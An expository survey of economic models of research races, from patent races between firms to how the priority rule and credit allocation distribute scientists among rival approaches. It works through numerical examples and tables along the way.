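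The rising effort in Reinganum's model comes from two special assumptions. Firms give up at a fixed final date, and they discount their costs while the present value of the prize stays the same however late they win it. Postponing research therefore lowers the present value of its cost without reducing the reward. If the final date is removed but the prize still keeps its present value, effort grows at exactly the discount rate, so at 10 percent it doubles about every seven years. Doraszelski shows that if firms also discount the prize and have no final date, they choose a constant effort, as in Lee and Wilde's model. This is some reassurance that the simpler models' results don't depend on preventing firms from revising their plans during the race. It also makes Reinganum's result weak evidence that real researchers would speed up as a race goes on.

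### Competition in the market and competition in research

Loury's question about market structure has two parts, because firms can compete both to sell today's product and to find the next one. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, separate the two and find that competition in the existing market leads to less innovation than monopoly does, while competition in research leads to more, possibly more than the social optimum. They compare the speed of research, the number of independent laboratories and the risks they take. The market may do research too fast while taking too little risk, so an industry could look very active and still neglect approaches that a planner would want tried.

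A different assumption about winning can overturn these findings. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz let each firm run as many projects as it likes. In their model, the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms, and the market does less research than would be best for society. The main difference is that more than one firm can succeed. If two do, they compete away the profits, so an extra project earns a profit only if every other project fails, which is also the only case in which society benefits from it. A firm therefore has no incentive to duplicate others' work to take their prize, but it still has too little incentive to do research because it can't capture the full value of its success.

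Castañeda traces this result to the model's omission of time. When he turned it into a race in which the first success takes everything, the market again ran too many projects, although the number of firms still made no difference. His version is a better fit for problems governed by the priority rule. Sah and Stiglitz's may fit better when two teams can both profit from solutions a few months apart, as two companies might from different drugs for the same disease. Because the two versions make opposite predictions about competitions that may look alike, choosing between them requires knowing what happens to the team that finishes second.

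### Two results from 2026

Whitmeyer's theorem that breakthroughs come too early doesn't assume exponential waiting times, as the earlier models do, but the excess has the same source as in Loury's model. If the rivals' combined hazard rate is constant, the benefit to the planner is r/(rivals' rate + r) of the benefit to the firm. With the figures from Loury's two-racer example, this fraction is about a twelfth, the same factor as before.

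The theorem assumes a fixed number of identical firms and a prize equal to the whole social value. It also assumes that each firm's cost depends only on the distribution it chooses, so a firm saves nothing when a rival wins, as in Loury's model. Speeding up is assumed never to become cheaper as a firm's chance of early success rises, and immediate success is assumed to cost more than it could be worth. The planner must give every firm the same distribution, so the theorem doesn't show whether closing some firms would be better.

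In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) ask how many competitors there should be in a contest over quality instead of speed. Each contestant pays for one attempt at a time, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to submit it or try again. The best submission wins a fixed prize, and contestants can't see each other's attempts. With N contestants, a cost of c per attempt and a prize of V, each contestant in equilibrium submits any result in the top Nc/V of the distribution.

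Suppose the prize is 10 and each attempt costs 1. With two contestants, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 20 percent, which takes five attempts on average. With five contestants, each stops at any result in the top half, which takes two. Either way, they make ten attempts in total on average and spend the whole prize, so as a group they gain nothing. But if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best submission averages 0.933 with two contestants and 0.917 with five, because each of the five stops searching too soon.

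Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that if contestants can make unlimited attempts, a planner who can set both the prize and the number of contestants wants exactly two, whatever the distribution of quality. One is too few because a contestant without a rival could win with a first attempt. They see this as support for Loury's conclusion that free entry brings in too many competitors. But a larger field is better if each contestant can make only a few attempts and there is a good chance of an extraordinary result. They mention Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded many COVID-19 vaccine candidates at once, as a case in which time was short and the best outcomes were worth far more than the average.

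Their model suits a competition for the best vaccine or the best design. It suits a conjecture less well, because a proof is either right or wrong and the first correct one ends the race. Their model also puts no value on finishing early, which is the only benefit of extra racers in Loury's model. The case for exactly two contestants therefore doesn't carry over to famous problems, but the effect behind it might. A researcher who expects many competitors has less reason to persist with a difficult approach.

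The competitors start out equal in all of these models and stay equal in the memoryless ones. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is hardly a race, because nobody can pull ahead. No team has any reason to give up, so all of them continue at full speed until one succeeds.

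## 1982 to 1987: Races between unequal competitors

In an asymmetric race, one competitor may be further along than another, have lower costs, value the prize more or be more patient. In business, one may also have a monopoly in the market that the invention would disrupt. Economists studied monopolists first because they wanted to know whether monopolies last.

### An incumbent with profits to lose

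Suppose again that buyers take 100 − p units of a product at a price of p, and that a monopolist makes each unit for 60. Its most profitable price is 80, which earns it 400 a year. Suppose also that a firm could invent a second method, which also costs 60 a unit, and that a patent on it would let a newcomer enter the market. If the two firms then competed by choosing how much to sell, each would earn about 178 a year. The newcomer would therefore gain about 178 a year by winning the patent, while the monopolist would lose about 222 a year if the newcomer won.

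In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modelled a race between a monopolist and a newcomer as an auction, in which the patent goes to the firm willing to spend the most on research. Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that the monopolist outbids the newcomer and stays a monopolist, even if it never uses the new method. The argument holds whenever competition would lower the two firms' combined profit.

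Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982, published in a journal in 1983) reached the opposite conclusion for major inventions. As in Lee and Wilde's model, the date of success is uncertain. Suppose the invention would lower the cost from 60 to 20. The winner could charge 60, a price at which the old method makes no profit, and would earn 1,600 a year whether it was the monopolist or the newcomer. But the monopolist also earns 400 a year until somebody succeeds, and it can make this income last longer by slowing its own research. In Lee and Wilde's condition, λ′(z) × (V − U) = 1, the current profit raises U, the value of still being in the race. The monopolist therefore gains less by winning than the newcomer does, and spends less on research.

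The difference between the newcomer and the monopolist may be small. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the new monopoly is worth 16,000. Suppose that a hazard rate of 0.05 costs 320 a year and that doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The newcomer then chooses a rate of 0.053 and the monopolist 0.046. The newcomer wins 54 percent of the time, and the race lasts ten years on average. If research cost a quarter as much, the race would last less than three years on average and the newcomer would win 52 percent of the time.

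Economists call the monopolist's reluctance the *replacement effect*, because an innovation would replace its existing profits. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* credits the idea to Arrow and contrasts it with the *preemptive effect* described by Gilbert and Newbery, which is the monopolist's incentive to keep a newcomer out. The preemptive effect can outweigh the replacement effect when the invention is minor. With a major invention, either firm would take the whole market if it won, so the monopolist has little or no extra incentive to preempt.

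Certainty about the invention date matters because it removes the benefit of delay. In the auction, a monopolist who doesn't patent the invention will lose the patent to the newcomer at almost the same date, so holding back doesn't prolong its profits. When the date is uncertain, any reduction in the monopolist's effort prolongs those profits on average.

Gilbert and Newbery replied that the real difference was the order of moves, since their auction in effect lets the monopolist commit first. They constructed an example without technological uncertainty in which both firms choose at once and the newcomer is more likely to win. Vickers concluded that the order of moves and technological uncertainty both matter. He also pointed out that moving first can be a disadvantage when losers can't recover their spending. A newcomer that had to commit first would spend nothing, knowing the monopolist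 would outbid it, and the monopolist would then win for almost nothing. He took this as a reason to study races in which each side moves many times.

Gilbert and Newbery's result can also fail if either of two patents would let the newcomer in, because the monopolist then has to win both. In the example, it would have to outbid 178 a year twice, spending more than 356 a year to protect 222.

Leading firms tend to keep their position. Kiedaisch cites evidence that the 200 American firms that spent the most on research in 1976 still accounted for more than 35 percent of the country's research spending in 2003. Preemption could explain this, but the same thing would happen if those firms were better at research. Neither effect matters much in a race for credit, because a mathematician loses no income when somebody else proves a conjecture. The exception might be someone whose reputation rests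 on the best partial result so far.

### A lead already gained

Being ahead matters in any race where past work counts. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a team's hazard rate rises with the time it has already spent on the problem, so research loses money at first and becomes profitable later. One team starts slightly before the other.

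Suppose, using invented figures, that the prize is worth 10 and a team working alone would expect to spend 8. If two teams competed to the end, each would expect to spend 6 and would win about half the time, so each would lose about 1 on average. One of them has to drop out, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that it is the later starter, however small the other team's head start.

The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival who never quits. After that, the leader won't quit, so the follower, who still expects a loss, has to leave. Both can foresee this, so the follower doesn't start, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's. Society saves the difference between 12 and 8 but waits a third longer for the solution.

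In a memoryless race with no entry cost, by contrast, adding an equally fast second team halves both each team's chance of winning and its expected spending, so if the race is worth running for one team alone, it is still worth running for both.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage race, in which teams make a preliminary invention and then a design that can be patented. The follower may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which can drive out the former leader. Both teams may therefore work on the first stage even though they couldn't both make a profit by continuing to the end.

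Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In another of their models, teams advance by steps, and each sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is 20, and in one period a team can take one step at a cost of 1 or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader takes a single step, the follower can sprint and tie for the prize. If both sprint, the follower loses the race and the money it spent. In equilibrium both teams choose at random, with the leader sprinting 70 percent of the time and the follower quitting 80 percent of the time and sprinting otherwise.

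A follower who is two or more steps behind always quits. The sooner teams learn of each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower quit, until almost any lead is enough. A larger prize makes tied teams speed up when they are further from the finish, which wastes money unless the time saved is worth the extra cost.

### Lower costs, a higher valuation and greater patience

The researcher nearer to the solution can still be the one who should give up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes two racers who take turns moving towards a finishing line. At each turn a racer decides how far to move, and neither can recover what they have spent.

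Suppose that covering a distance of d in one turn costs d². Ann values the prize at 100 and is 9 from the finish, while Ben values it at 50 and is 8 away. Ann could finish in one turn for 81, but the same would cost Ben 64, more than the prize is worth to him. He could try to finish in two turns, but once he came close, Ann would finish at once. Because she could do this, Ben gives up, and Ann can take three turns for a total of 27.

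Lower costs can make up for a lower valuation. If Ben's costs were halved, he could finish in one turn for 32, and the prize would go to whoever had the next turn. Harris and Vickers show that such cases become rare as turns become shorter. One racer then nearly always has a decisive advantage from the start, and proceeds as they would without a rival.

Discount rates matter because a racer spends effort throughout the race but receives the prize only at the end. Each racer in the model discounts both costs and prize at their own rate, ρ. Suppose two researchers would each value fame at 100 when it arrives in ten years. That fame is worth 74 today to the one whose ρ is 3 percent and 37 to the one whose ρ is 10 percent, so the more patient researcher will spend more effort to stay in the race. Vickers shows that a racer with a lower discount rate can make the rival give up from a larger set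 of positions. The discount rate makes no difference to a racer who can finish in a single turn, because they receive the prize as soon as they have made the effort.

The racers in these models know exactly how far they are from the finish, unlike anyone working on an open conjecture. The later theory of unequal scientists who may decline to enter again used memoryless races, in which past work doesn't affect the chance of success.

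### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

Vickers modelled a race in several stages to combine uncertainty with the possibility of a lead. Each of the two racers chooses a hazard rate for completing the next stage and can change it whenever either completes a stage. The yearly cost is half the square of the hazard rate, the prize is 1 and neither racer discounts the future. The table gives the hazard rates he calculated for up to three stages. The chances of winning and the mean waits for a solution follow from these rates.

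| Stages left for the leader and the rival | Leader's hazard rate | Rival's hazard rate | Leader's chance of winning | Mean wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 4.7 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 6.2 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 7.9 |

In this model, a racer's hazard rate equals the gain in expected payoff from completing the next stage. When both racers have one stage left, each expects a payoff of 0.33, and success would raise it to 1, a gain of 0.67. A leader whose rival is one stage behind expects 0.62, so finishing adds only 0.38. The rival expects 0.08, and completing a stage would draw it level and raise that to 0.33, a gain of 0.25. Both therefore work less than they would if level, and the leader works harder than the rival.

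When both racers have one stage left, the race lasts 0.8 years on average, but when one has one stage left and the other is two stages behind, it lasts 4.7 years. That is longer than two level racers take to complete two stages. The model exaggerates this slowdown because it leaves out discounting, so a racer with no serious rival has no reason to hurry.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same two patterns in a race where only the gap between the competitors matters. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found them in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower catches the leader. In Vickers's tug-of-war version, the first racer to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize. A racer one stage ahead is twice as likely as the rival to complete the next stage, and a racer three stages ahead is eight times as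 likely.

Rasmusen notes that in some models the follower works harder than the leader, so the lead tends to alternate. Vickers found that when firms race for one patent after another, either the leader or the follower can work harder, depending on how fiercely the firms compete for customers. The finding that the leader works harder is most convincing for a single prize that goes entirely to one racer, as is usual for a famous problem.

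### When discouragement saves money and when it costs time

The simplest way to see how inequality discourages a weaker racer is to let each racer's chance of winning be proportional to spending. If the two spend z₁ and z₂, the first racer's expected payoff is

V₁ × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − z₁

and the last dollar is just worth spending when

V₁ × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = 1

The second racer has the same condition with the numbers swapped. Together the two conditions imply that each racer spends in proportion to their valuation, and that total spending is V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂). If both racers value the prize at 100, each spends 25. If one values it at 150 and the other at 50, they spend 28.1 and 9.4, so the total falls from 50 to 37.5. The weaker racer cuts back by 15.6, and the stronger one, who now faces less opposition, adds only 3.1. With valuations of 190 and 10, total spending is 9.5.

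The average valuation is 100 in all three cases, so inequality alone causes the decline. Improving one racer's ability can instead raise total effort. Suppose both value the prize at 100, but one can now buy the same effort at half the price. In equilibrium each spends 22.2, less than before, but the more efficient racer gets twice as much effort for the money. Measured at the old price, total effort rises from 50 to 66.7, even though the weaker racer does a little less.

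Lower spending is a pure saving if spending only determines who wins, but if it also brings the solution closer, the saving has to be weighed against the delay. Suppose the mean wait is inversely proportional to total spending, and is three years when the racers spend 50. With valuations of 150 and 50, they spend 37.5 and the mean wait is four years. At a social discount rate of 2 percent, the extra year costs 1.7 percent of the solution's value, while the racers save 12.5. Discouragement therefore benefits society only if the solution is worth less than about 715.

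The threshold is about seven times the average valuation of the prize. Cabral and Polak (2012) reach a similar conclusion about a dominant firm and a small rival. Under the conditions they specify, greater dominance discourages the rival's research more than it encourages the dominant firm's, and society is worse off if innovation is important enough.

Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that the proportional formula builds in one source of discouragement. If one racer spends 30 and the other 10, an extra unit of spending by the weaker racer raises its chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points. If the stronger racer spends 40 instead, the same extra unit raises that chance by only 1.6 points. They call this *suppression* and propose a formula that also allows the opposite, *empowerment*, in which the leader's spending makes the other racer's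 spending more effective. This could happen if the leader's discoveries leak through imitation or through employees who change jobs.

Their model changes how widely the example applies, but not its arithmetic. Where ideas leak quickly, a strong leader may discourage a weaker rival less, or even help them. But their results for racers who know each other's costs assume equal costs, so they don't show what would happen with valuations of 150 and 50. The model is also static, so it can't show whether a racer who falls behind would slow down or quit.

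### Evidence from drug patents and disk drives

Differences in cash can make otherwise similar teams unequal. A firm that borrows to pay for research has to promise the lender part of the prize, which weakens its incentive to work, and the lender can't easily check how hard it is working. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) added this problem to Reinganum's model of unequal firms and tested the resulting prediction on American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. A firm was more likely to win a patent if it had more cash before the race, and less likely if its rivals had more. This held after accounting for the firm's existing technology and patent record. A firm's total assets generally mattered more than its cash, though by the late 1990s cash mattered as much.

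This is fairly good evidence that finance helps firms win, but no public list exists of the firms that raced for each patent, so Schroth and Szalay had to infer the likely competitors from the firms' earlier patents. Firms with promising research may also find it easier to raise money. The result also does not prove that rich rivals discourage poor ones, because a racer's chance of winning falls when a rival speeds up, even if the racer works as hard as before.

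A more direct test is whether firms change their research when their rivals do. Schroth and Szalay mention a study by Cockburn and Henderson of individual projects at ten large drug companies, in which the companies' research investments were only weakly correlated. They add that the study may have missed responses by smaller firms.

Evidence on whether leaders work harder is mixed. Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found that leading British drug firms innovated more often than others, but Lerner found that among disk-drive makers between 1971 and 1988, the firms with the best technology were less likely to improve it than the firms behind them. The results may differ because a patent can shut out a drug company that comes second, whereas a disk-drive maker that improved its product could profit even if a rival had got there first.

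## 1987 to 2011: From patents to scientific credit

A company that solves a technical problem can keep its method secret and sell the product, but a scientist who keeps a result secret gets no recognition, because colleagues can't credit what they haven't read. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, compared science and technology on this basis. In their account, scientists add to a stock of knowledge that anyone may use, while technologists look for discoveries that will bring somebody an income. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, stress that the two differ in the rules people work under, not in their subject. A military laboratory that keeps its findings secret counts as technology, even though the government pays for it.

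A patent is worth what customers will pay for the invention, but other scientists decide how much recognition a solution brings, through citations, appointments and awards. A research community could therefore choose to change the size of the prize, which it could not do with a market price.

Universities reward results because they can't observe effort. An employer who sees no proof from a mathematician after six years can't tell whether she was lazy or unlucky. Paying her only for results would make her work hard, but she would bear all the risk of failing despite that work. According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, the best contract is close to a fixed fee if the work is very risky or the researcher very averse to risk, and otherwise gives her nearly the full value of what she produces. Academic science combines the two. In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), Dasgupta and David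 describe the usual arrangement as a set salary plus rewards for being first.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) gives a practical reason for awarding the runner-up nothing: it is often impossible to discover afterwards how far behind the losers were. Once a proof is public, anyone can claim to have nearly had it. The structure of DNA may be an exception. The biologist Peter Medawar was sure that if Watson and Crick had not found it, someone else would have, "almost certainly Linus Pauling, and almost certainly very soon".

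Dasgupta and David concluded that the institutions of open science can't be expected to allocate research effort optimally, but that they serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, within the funds society is willing to provide. This conclusion is about science as a whole, and doesn't settle how well the priority rule distributes researchers among problems, or among approaches to the same problem.

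### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin asked whether competing teams choose research projects that are too similar. In their model, two teams each pick a project from a range. Teams with closer projects are more likely to get similar results. Projects far from the middle of the range cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it receives its full value. Because the prize equals the social value and the number of teams is fixed, any remaining inefficiency must come from the winner taking everything.

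An invented example shows how the difficulty arises. Two teams are racing to solve a problem, and a standard method has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If both teams use this method, they succeed or fail together and are equally likely to be first, so each has a 25 percent chance of winning. An unusual method has a 30 percent chance of working, whether or not the standard method works. A team that switched to it would have a 22.5 percent chance of winning, so neither team switches. Yet a switch would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem by 15 percentage points, from 50 to 65 percent. The team that kept the standard method would gain even more than that, because its own chance of winning would rise by 17.5 points, from 25 to 42.5 percent.

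Dasgupta and Maskin prove that in a symmetric equilibrium the projects are too similar if two conditions hold. First, moving the projects closer together raises the probability of identical results the most, and the effect declines steadily as the results differ more. Second, the distribution of results is symmetric between good and bad outcomes. They also prove it for research that either succeeds or fails, without assuming that the winner captures the full social value or that the teams are indifferent to risk. This version assumes that all projects cost the same, that none has more than an even chance of success, and that the project in the middle of the range has the best chance. It also assumes that the correlation between the teams' outcomes falls steadily as their projects move apart, and that a team gains at least twice as much by succeeding alone as by succeeding alongside its rival.

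Both proofs need the unusual projects to be more expensive or less promising. In the example, a team would switch to an independent method if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that in a winner-take-all patent race neither firms nor society care about correlation between projects for its own sake. In a later model, from Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), a merger reduces duplication but also the variety of projects, so reducing the number of competitors is not an obvious remedy.

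Dasgupta and Maskin also thought that competition could lead to too much risk, whereas Dasgupta and Stiglitz had found that it might lead to too little. In one of their examples, a team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose either the same range or a range from 3 to 6. Either way, the rival's average result is 4.5 and the team's chance of winning is one half. But if the rival chooses the wider range, the team loses more often when its result is good and wins more often when its result is poor, so its expected prize falls from 2.33 to 2.28. The rival's expected prize rises by 0.28, while the expected value of the better result rises by only 0.22. So if the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the rival will choose it even though the extra cost exceeds the benefit to society.

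The general result requires that very good outcomes not be too rare. If x is a team's result and f(x) its probability density, the condition is 1 + x f′(x)/f(x) > 0. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee likewise found that whether competitors take more or less risk than is best for society depends on how skewed the distribution of outcomes is, so neither error is the general rule. The argument about similar projects seems more useful for famous problems, because a proof is either right or wrong and promising methods are usually well known. It implies that too many teams can be working on one method while too few work on another.

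### How the pursuit of credit spreads researchers out

A race for credit can also lead researchers to try more varied methods than they would if they cared only about the truth. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any individual has a better chance with crystallography, so chemists who care only about the truth all choose it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

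In a neighbouring country, the chemists want the prize that goes to whoever discovers the structure. If an approach succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance of the prize is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it. Crystallography is more likely to succeed, but if enough chemists are using it, an ambitious chemist does better by building models.

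Kitcher argued more broadly that a field may need some people to work on ideas that look inferior. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that continents could not move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than unanimity would have been. A scientist might take on such work for the good of the field, but the desire for credit can produce a similar division of labour even if nobody has that motive.

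Suppose 100 researchers choose between two approaches, of which at most one can work. With n researchers on the first approach and m on the second, the chances of success are

first approach: 0.6n/(n + 10)

second approach: 0.4m/(m + 10)

Each researcher compares the *average* chance on the two approaches, meaning the chance that the approach succeeds divided by the number of people using it. People keep moving to the approach with the higher average until the two are equal:

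0.6/(n + 10) = 0.4/(m + 10)

Since m = 100 − n, this puts 62 researchers on the first approach and 38 on the second. Each researcher has a 0.83 percent chance of getting the credit, and the field has an 83.3 percent chance of solving the problem. If all 100 had chosen the better approach, the field's chance would have been 54.5 percent.

A planner who wants the problem solved compares *marginal* chances instead, meaning how much one more researcher would add to each approach's chance of success. The planner stops moving people when

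6/(n + 10)² = 4/(m + 10)²

This puts about 56 researchers on the first approach and 44 on the second. The two answers differ because a researcher's chance of credit comes mostly at the expense of others on the same approach. In equilibrium, one more person on the first approach would add about 0.12 percentage points to the field's chance of success, and one more on the second would add 0.17. Each researcher's chance of credit is much higher, at 0.83 percent.

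The mistake hardly matters in this example. Moving from 62 to 56 raises the field's chance of success by less than a fifth of a percentage point, to 83.5 percent. The equilibrium and an even split both give 83.3 percent. Nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing everyone from crowding onto one approach, which competition for credit has already done.

The mistake is more serious when one approach needs far fewer researchers than the other to become promising. Suppose the chances of success are 0.4n/(n + 1) and 0.4m/(m + 100). Both approach 40 percent as more people work on them, but the first reaches half that with one researcher, while the second needs 100. If researchers follow their self-interest, at least 99 choose the first approach, where almost all of them are competing for credit that somebody would have earned anyway. The field then has about a 40 percent chance of success.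 The optimum is 17 on the first and 83 on the second, which gives 56 percent.

In one version of his model, Kitcher lets the chance of success rise quickly at first and then level off, as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the approach's full potential and k is how fast it responds to effort. The optimum for N researchers is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

while self-interest puts roughly Np₁/(p₁ + p₂) on the first approach, provided that k is large and the second approach is not too unpromising. With 100 researchers, k = 0.1 and potentials of 0.6 and 0.3, the planner wants 53 people on the first approach but competition puts about 67 there. The optimum is closer to an even split because both approaches are by then near their full potential, so extra people add little to either.

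### When nobody wants to go first

Some approaches need several people before they have any real chance of success. Kitcher models this with a curve in which the chance of success rises slowly as researchers join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose there are two approaches, and the curve levels off at 30 researchers for both, with a 50 percent chance of success for the first and 40 percent for the second. If all 100 researchers are on the first approach, each has a 0.5 percent chance of getting the credit. A single researcher who left for the second would have only a 0.13 percent chance, so nobody leaves. The field's chance of solving the problem stays at 50 percent, although it could reach 90 percent if at least 30 people worked on each approach.

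Five researchers who left together would each have a 0.59 percent chance. Others would then improve their own chances by joining them, until about 56 people were on the first approach and 44 on the second, which is one of the best possible divisions. Ordinary competition for credit can't solve this problem, because each researcher does best to stay as long as the others do. Kitcher therefore saw an advantage in laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once.

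Kitcher applied the same reasoning to rival theories. If the evidence makes one theory 51 percent likely to be true and the other 49 percent, rational chemists would all believe the first. But if they want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, about 51 percent of them will work on the first and 49 percent on the second, provided the community starts out divided. This keeps chemists working on both theories until somebody can settle the question, but it depends on scientists being willing to work on a theory they think is probably false.

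### Why only the first success earns credit

In Kitcher's model, two approaches can't both succeed, so he didn't need to ask what the second success should earn. Strevens took up that question in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way of allocating people among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well when later successes add little to the first, as with a second proof of the same theorem or a second discovery of the same molecule's structure.

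Suppose the same two approaches, with chances of 0.6n/(n + 10) and 0.4m/(m + 10), now succeed or fail independently. If a second solution is as valuable as the first, as may be true of two drugs that help different patients, the planner still wants 56 researchers on the better approach. If a second solution is worth nothing, work on the weaker approach is useless whenever the better one succeeds, which is more than half the time, while work on the better approach is useless only when the weaker one succeeds, which is about a third of the time. The planner therefore moves researchers to the better approach until it has 61.

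The table compares four ways of giving credit. The field can credit every successful approach or only the first. If both approaches succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The people working on a successful approach may have equal chances of getting its credit, as in Kitcher's model, or the credit may depend on how much one more person adds to the approach's chance of success.

| Who gets credit | Basis of each person's credit | Researchers on the better approach |
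|---|---|---|
| Every successful approach | What one more person adds | 56 |
| Only the first | What one more person adds | 58 |
| Every successful approach | Equal chances | 62 |
| Only the first | Equal chances | 66 |

The priority rule moves people towards the better approach, because those on the weaker one are more likely to succeed only after the other approach has. If credit depends on what one more person adds, this shift, from 56 to 58, is an improvement when a second success is worthless, because the optimum is then 61. It is a mistake when a second success is as valuable as the first. The priority rule stops short of 61 because a winner gets full credit even when the other approach would soon have succeeded too.

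If everyone working on an approach has an equal chance of getting the credit for it, the better approach is already slightly overcrowded, and the priority rule makes the overcrowding worse. Strevens's argument therefore depends both on later successes being worthless and on credit reflecting what each person contributes. A name in a list of fifty authors is a poor measure of contribution.

Giving full credit to everyone who solves a problem independently would remove the reason to avoid crowded problems, though it would be kinder. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, give the example of n researchers who are each certain to solve whichever problem they choose. One problem is worth slightly more than 1 and all the others are worth exactly 1. With full credit for every solver, all n researchers choose the same problem, and society gets a value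 of about 1 when it could have had n. The outcome is nearly as bad if researchers who share a discovery each keep 90 percent of the credit and the most popular problem is worth slightly more than 1.11. This matters because losers in real races seem to keep more credit than the priority rule suggests. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill on structural biology, found that winners get more attention than losers but not all of it.

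One objection to Kitcher's model is that its researchers know each approach's chance of success and how many people are using it. Kitcher defended this as an idealisation of scientists' rough sense that an approach is overcrowded or neglected. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's model and Strevens's, and in *Division of Cognitive Labor* Weisberg describes an alternative in which scientists have to learn how good each approach is by exploring. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) objects that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on self-interest. For example, a funder that reserves some grants for an unpopular approach can supply the five people who have to move together.

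The most damaging objection is that a second success can be valuable as confirmation of the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the case for the priority rule assumes that published findings will hold up when others repeat the work. Many do not, and a rule that gives the second team little or nothing discourages researchers from checking. Dasgupta and Maskin had explicitly set independent confirmation aside when they said that a second discovery adds nothing. The objection is strong for experimental science, weaker for mathematics, where others can check a proof without discovering it again, and weakest where a computer has checked the proof.

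### Correcting the allocation by changing the credit

If credit draws people to the wrong approach, a field could try changing the credit. In the first example, with 62 researchers on the better approach and 38 on the other, giving 22 percent more credit for a success on the weaker approach would be enough. The expected credit per researcher would then be equal on both approaches when 56 people work on the better one. In the example of the quick and slow approaches, a success on the slow one would have to earn ten times as much credit.

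Another method is to charge people for crowding. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) analyses players who divide their resources among projects and shows that they reach the social optimum if each pays for the congestion she imposes on the others. If project i succeeds with probability aᵢn/(n + bᵢ) and N researchers are available, the optimal number on each project that is worth pursuing is

nᵢ = (N + B) × √(aᵢbᵢ)/S − bᵢ

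where B is the sum of the b's and S the sum of the terms √(ab) for those projects. With a = 0.6 and 0.4 and both b's equal to 10, this again gives 56 and 44. The charge would be steep, at 85 percent of a researcher's expected credit on the better approach and 81 percent on the weaker. That would hardly matter if people could only choose between the two approaches, but it would remove most of the incentive to work on the problem at all.

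Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, extended the analysis from rival approaches to problems of different importance. Two common complaints are that some questions receive more credit than they deserve and that famous researchers often get more credit than others for similar contributions, which Merton called the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren showed that both kinds of unfairness can make a research community more productive.

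Each researcher in their game chooses one problem. Problem j is worth wⱼ to society, and researcher i solves it with probability pᵢⱼ, independently of the others. Those who solve a problem split credit of wⱼ equally. If each of them is equally likely to be first, this is the same on average as giving all the credit to the first. Society gets wⱼ only once, however many researchers solve the problem.

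Kleinberg and Oren proved that every equilibrium of this game achieves at least half of the greatest possible expected value to society. With n identical researchers, the optimum can be 2 − 1/n times the value of an equilibrium, which approaches 2 as n grows. Suppose ten researchers can each solve any problem with certainty, and one problem is worth 10 while nine others are worth 1 each. If all ten work on the big problem, each gets credit of 1, and nobody gains by leaving. Society gets 10, but would get 19 if each researcher took a different problem. Lowering the credit for the big problem to 1.5 would fix this, because a second researcher on it would get only 0.75, less than the 1 available for any other problem.

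An important problem can deserve less credit than its value would suggest if it is easy, and a hard one may need more. Suppose two researchers each choose between an easy problem, which is worth 1 and certain to be solved, and a hard problem, which is worth 4 and which each has a 10 percent chance of solving. If credit equals value and both choose the easy problem, each gets 0.5, while moving to the hard one would bring an expected 0.4. Both stay, and society gets 1 instead of the 1.4 it would expect if they split up. Credit of more than 5 for the hard problem would make one of them move. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) gives a similar summary of Kleinberg and Oren's main finding, that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure somebody solves them.

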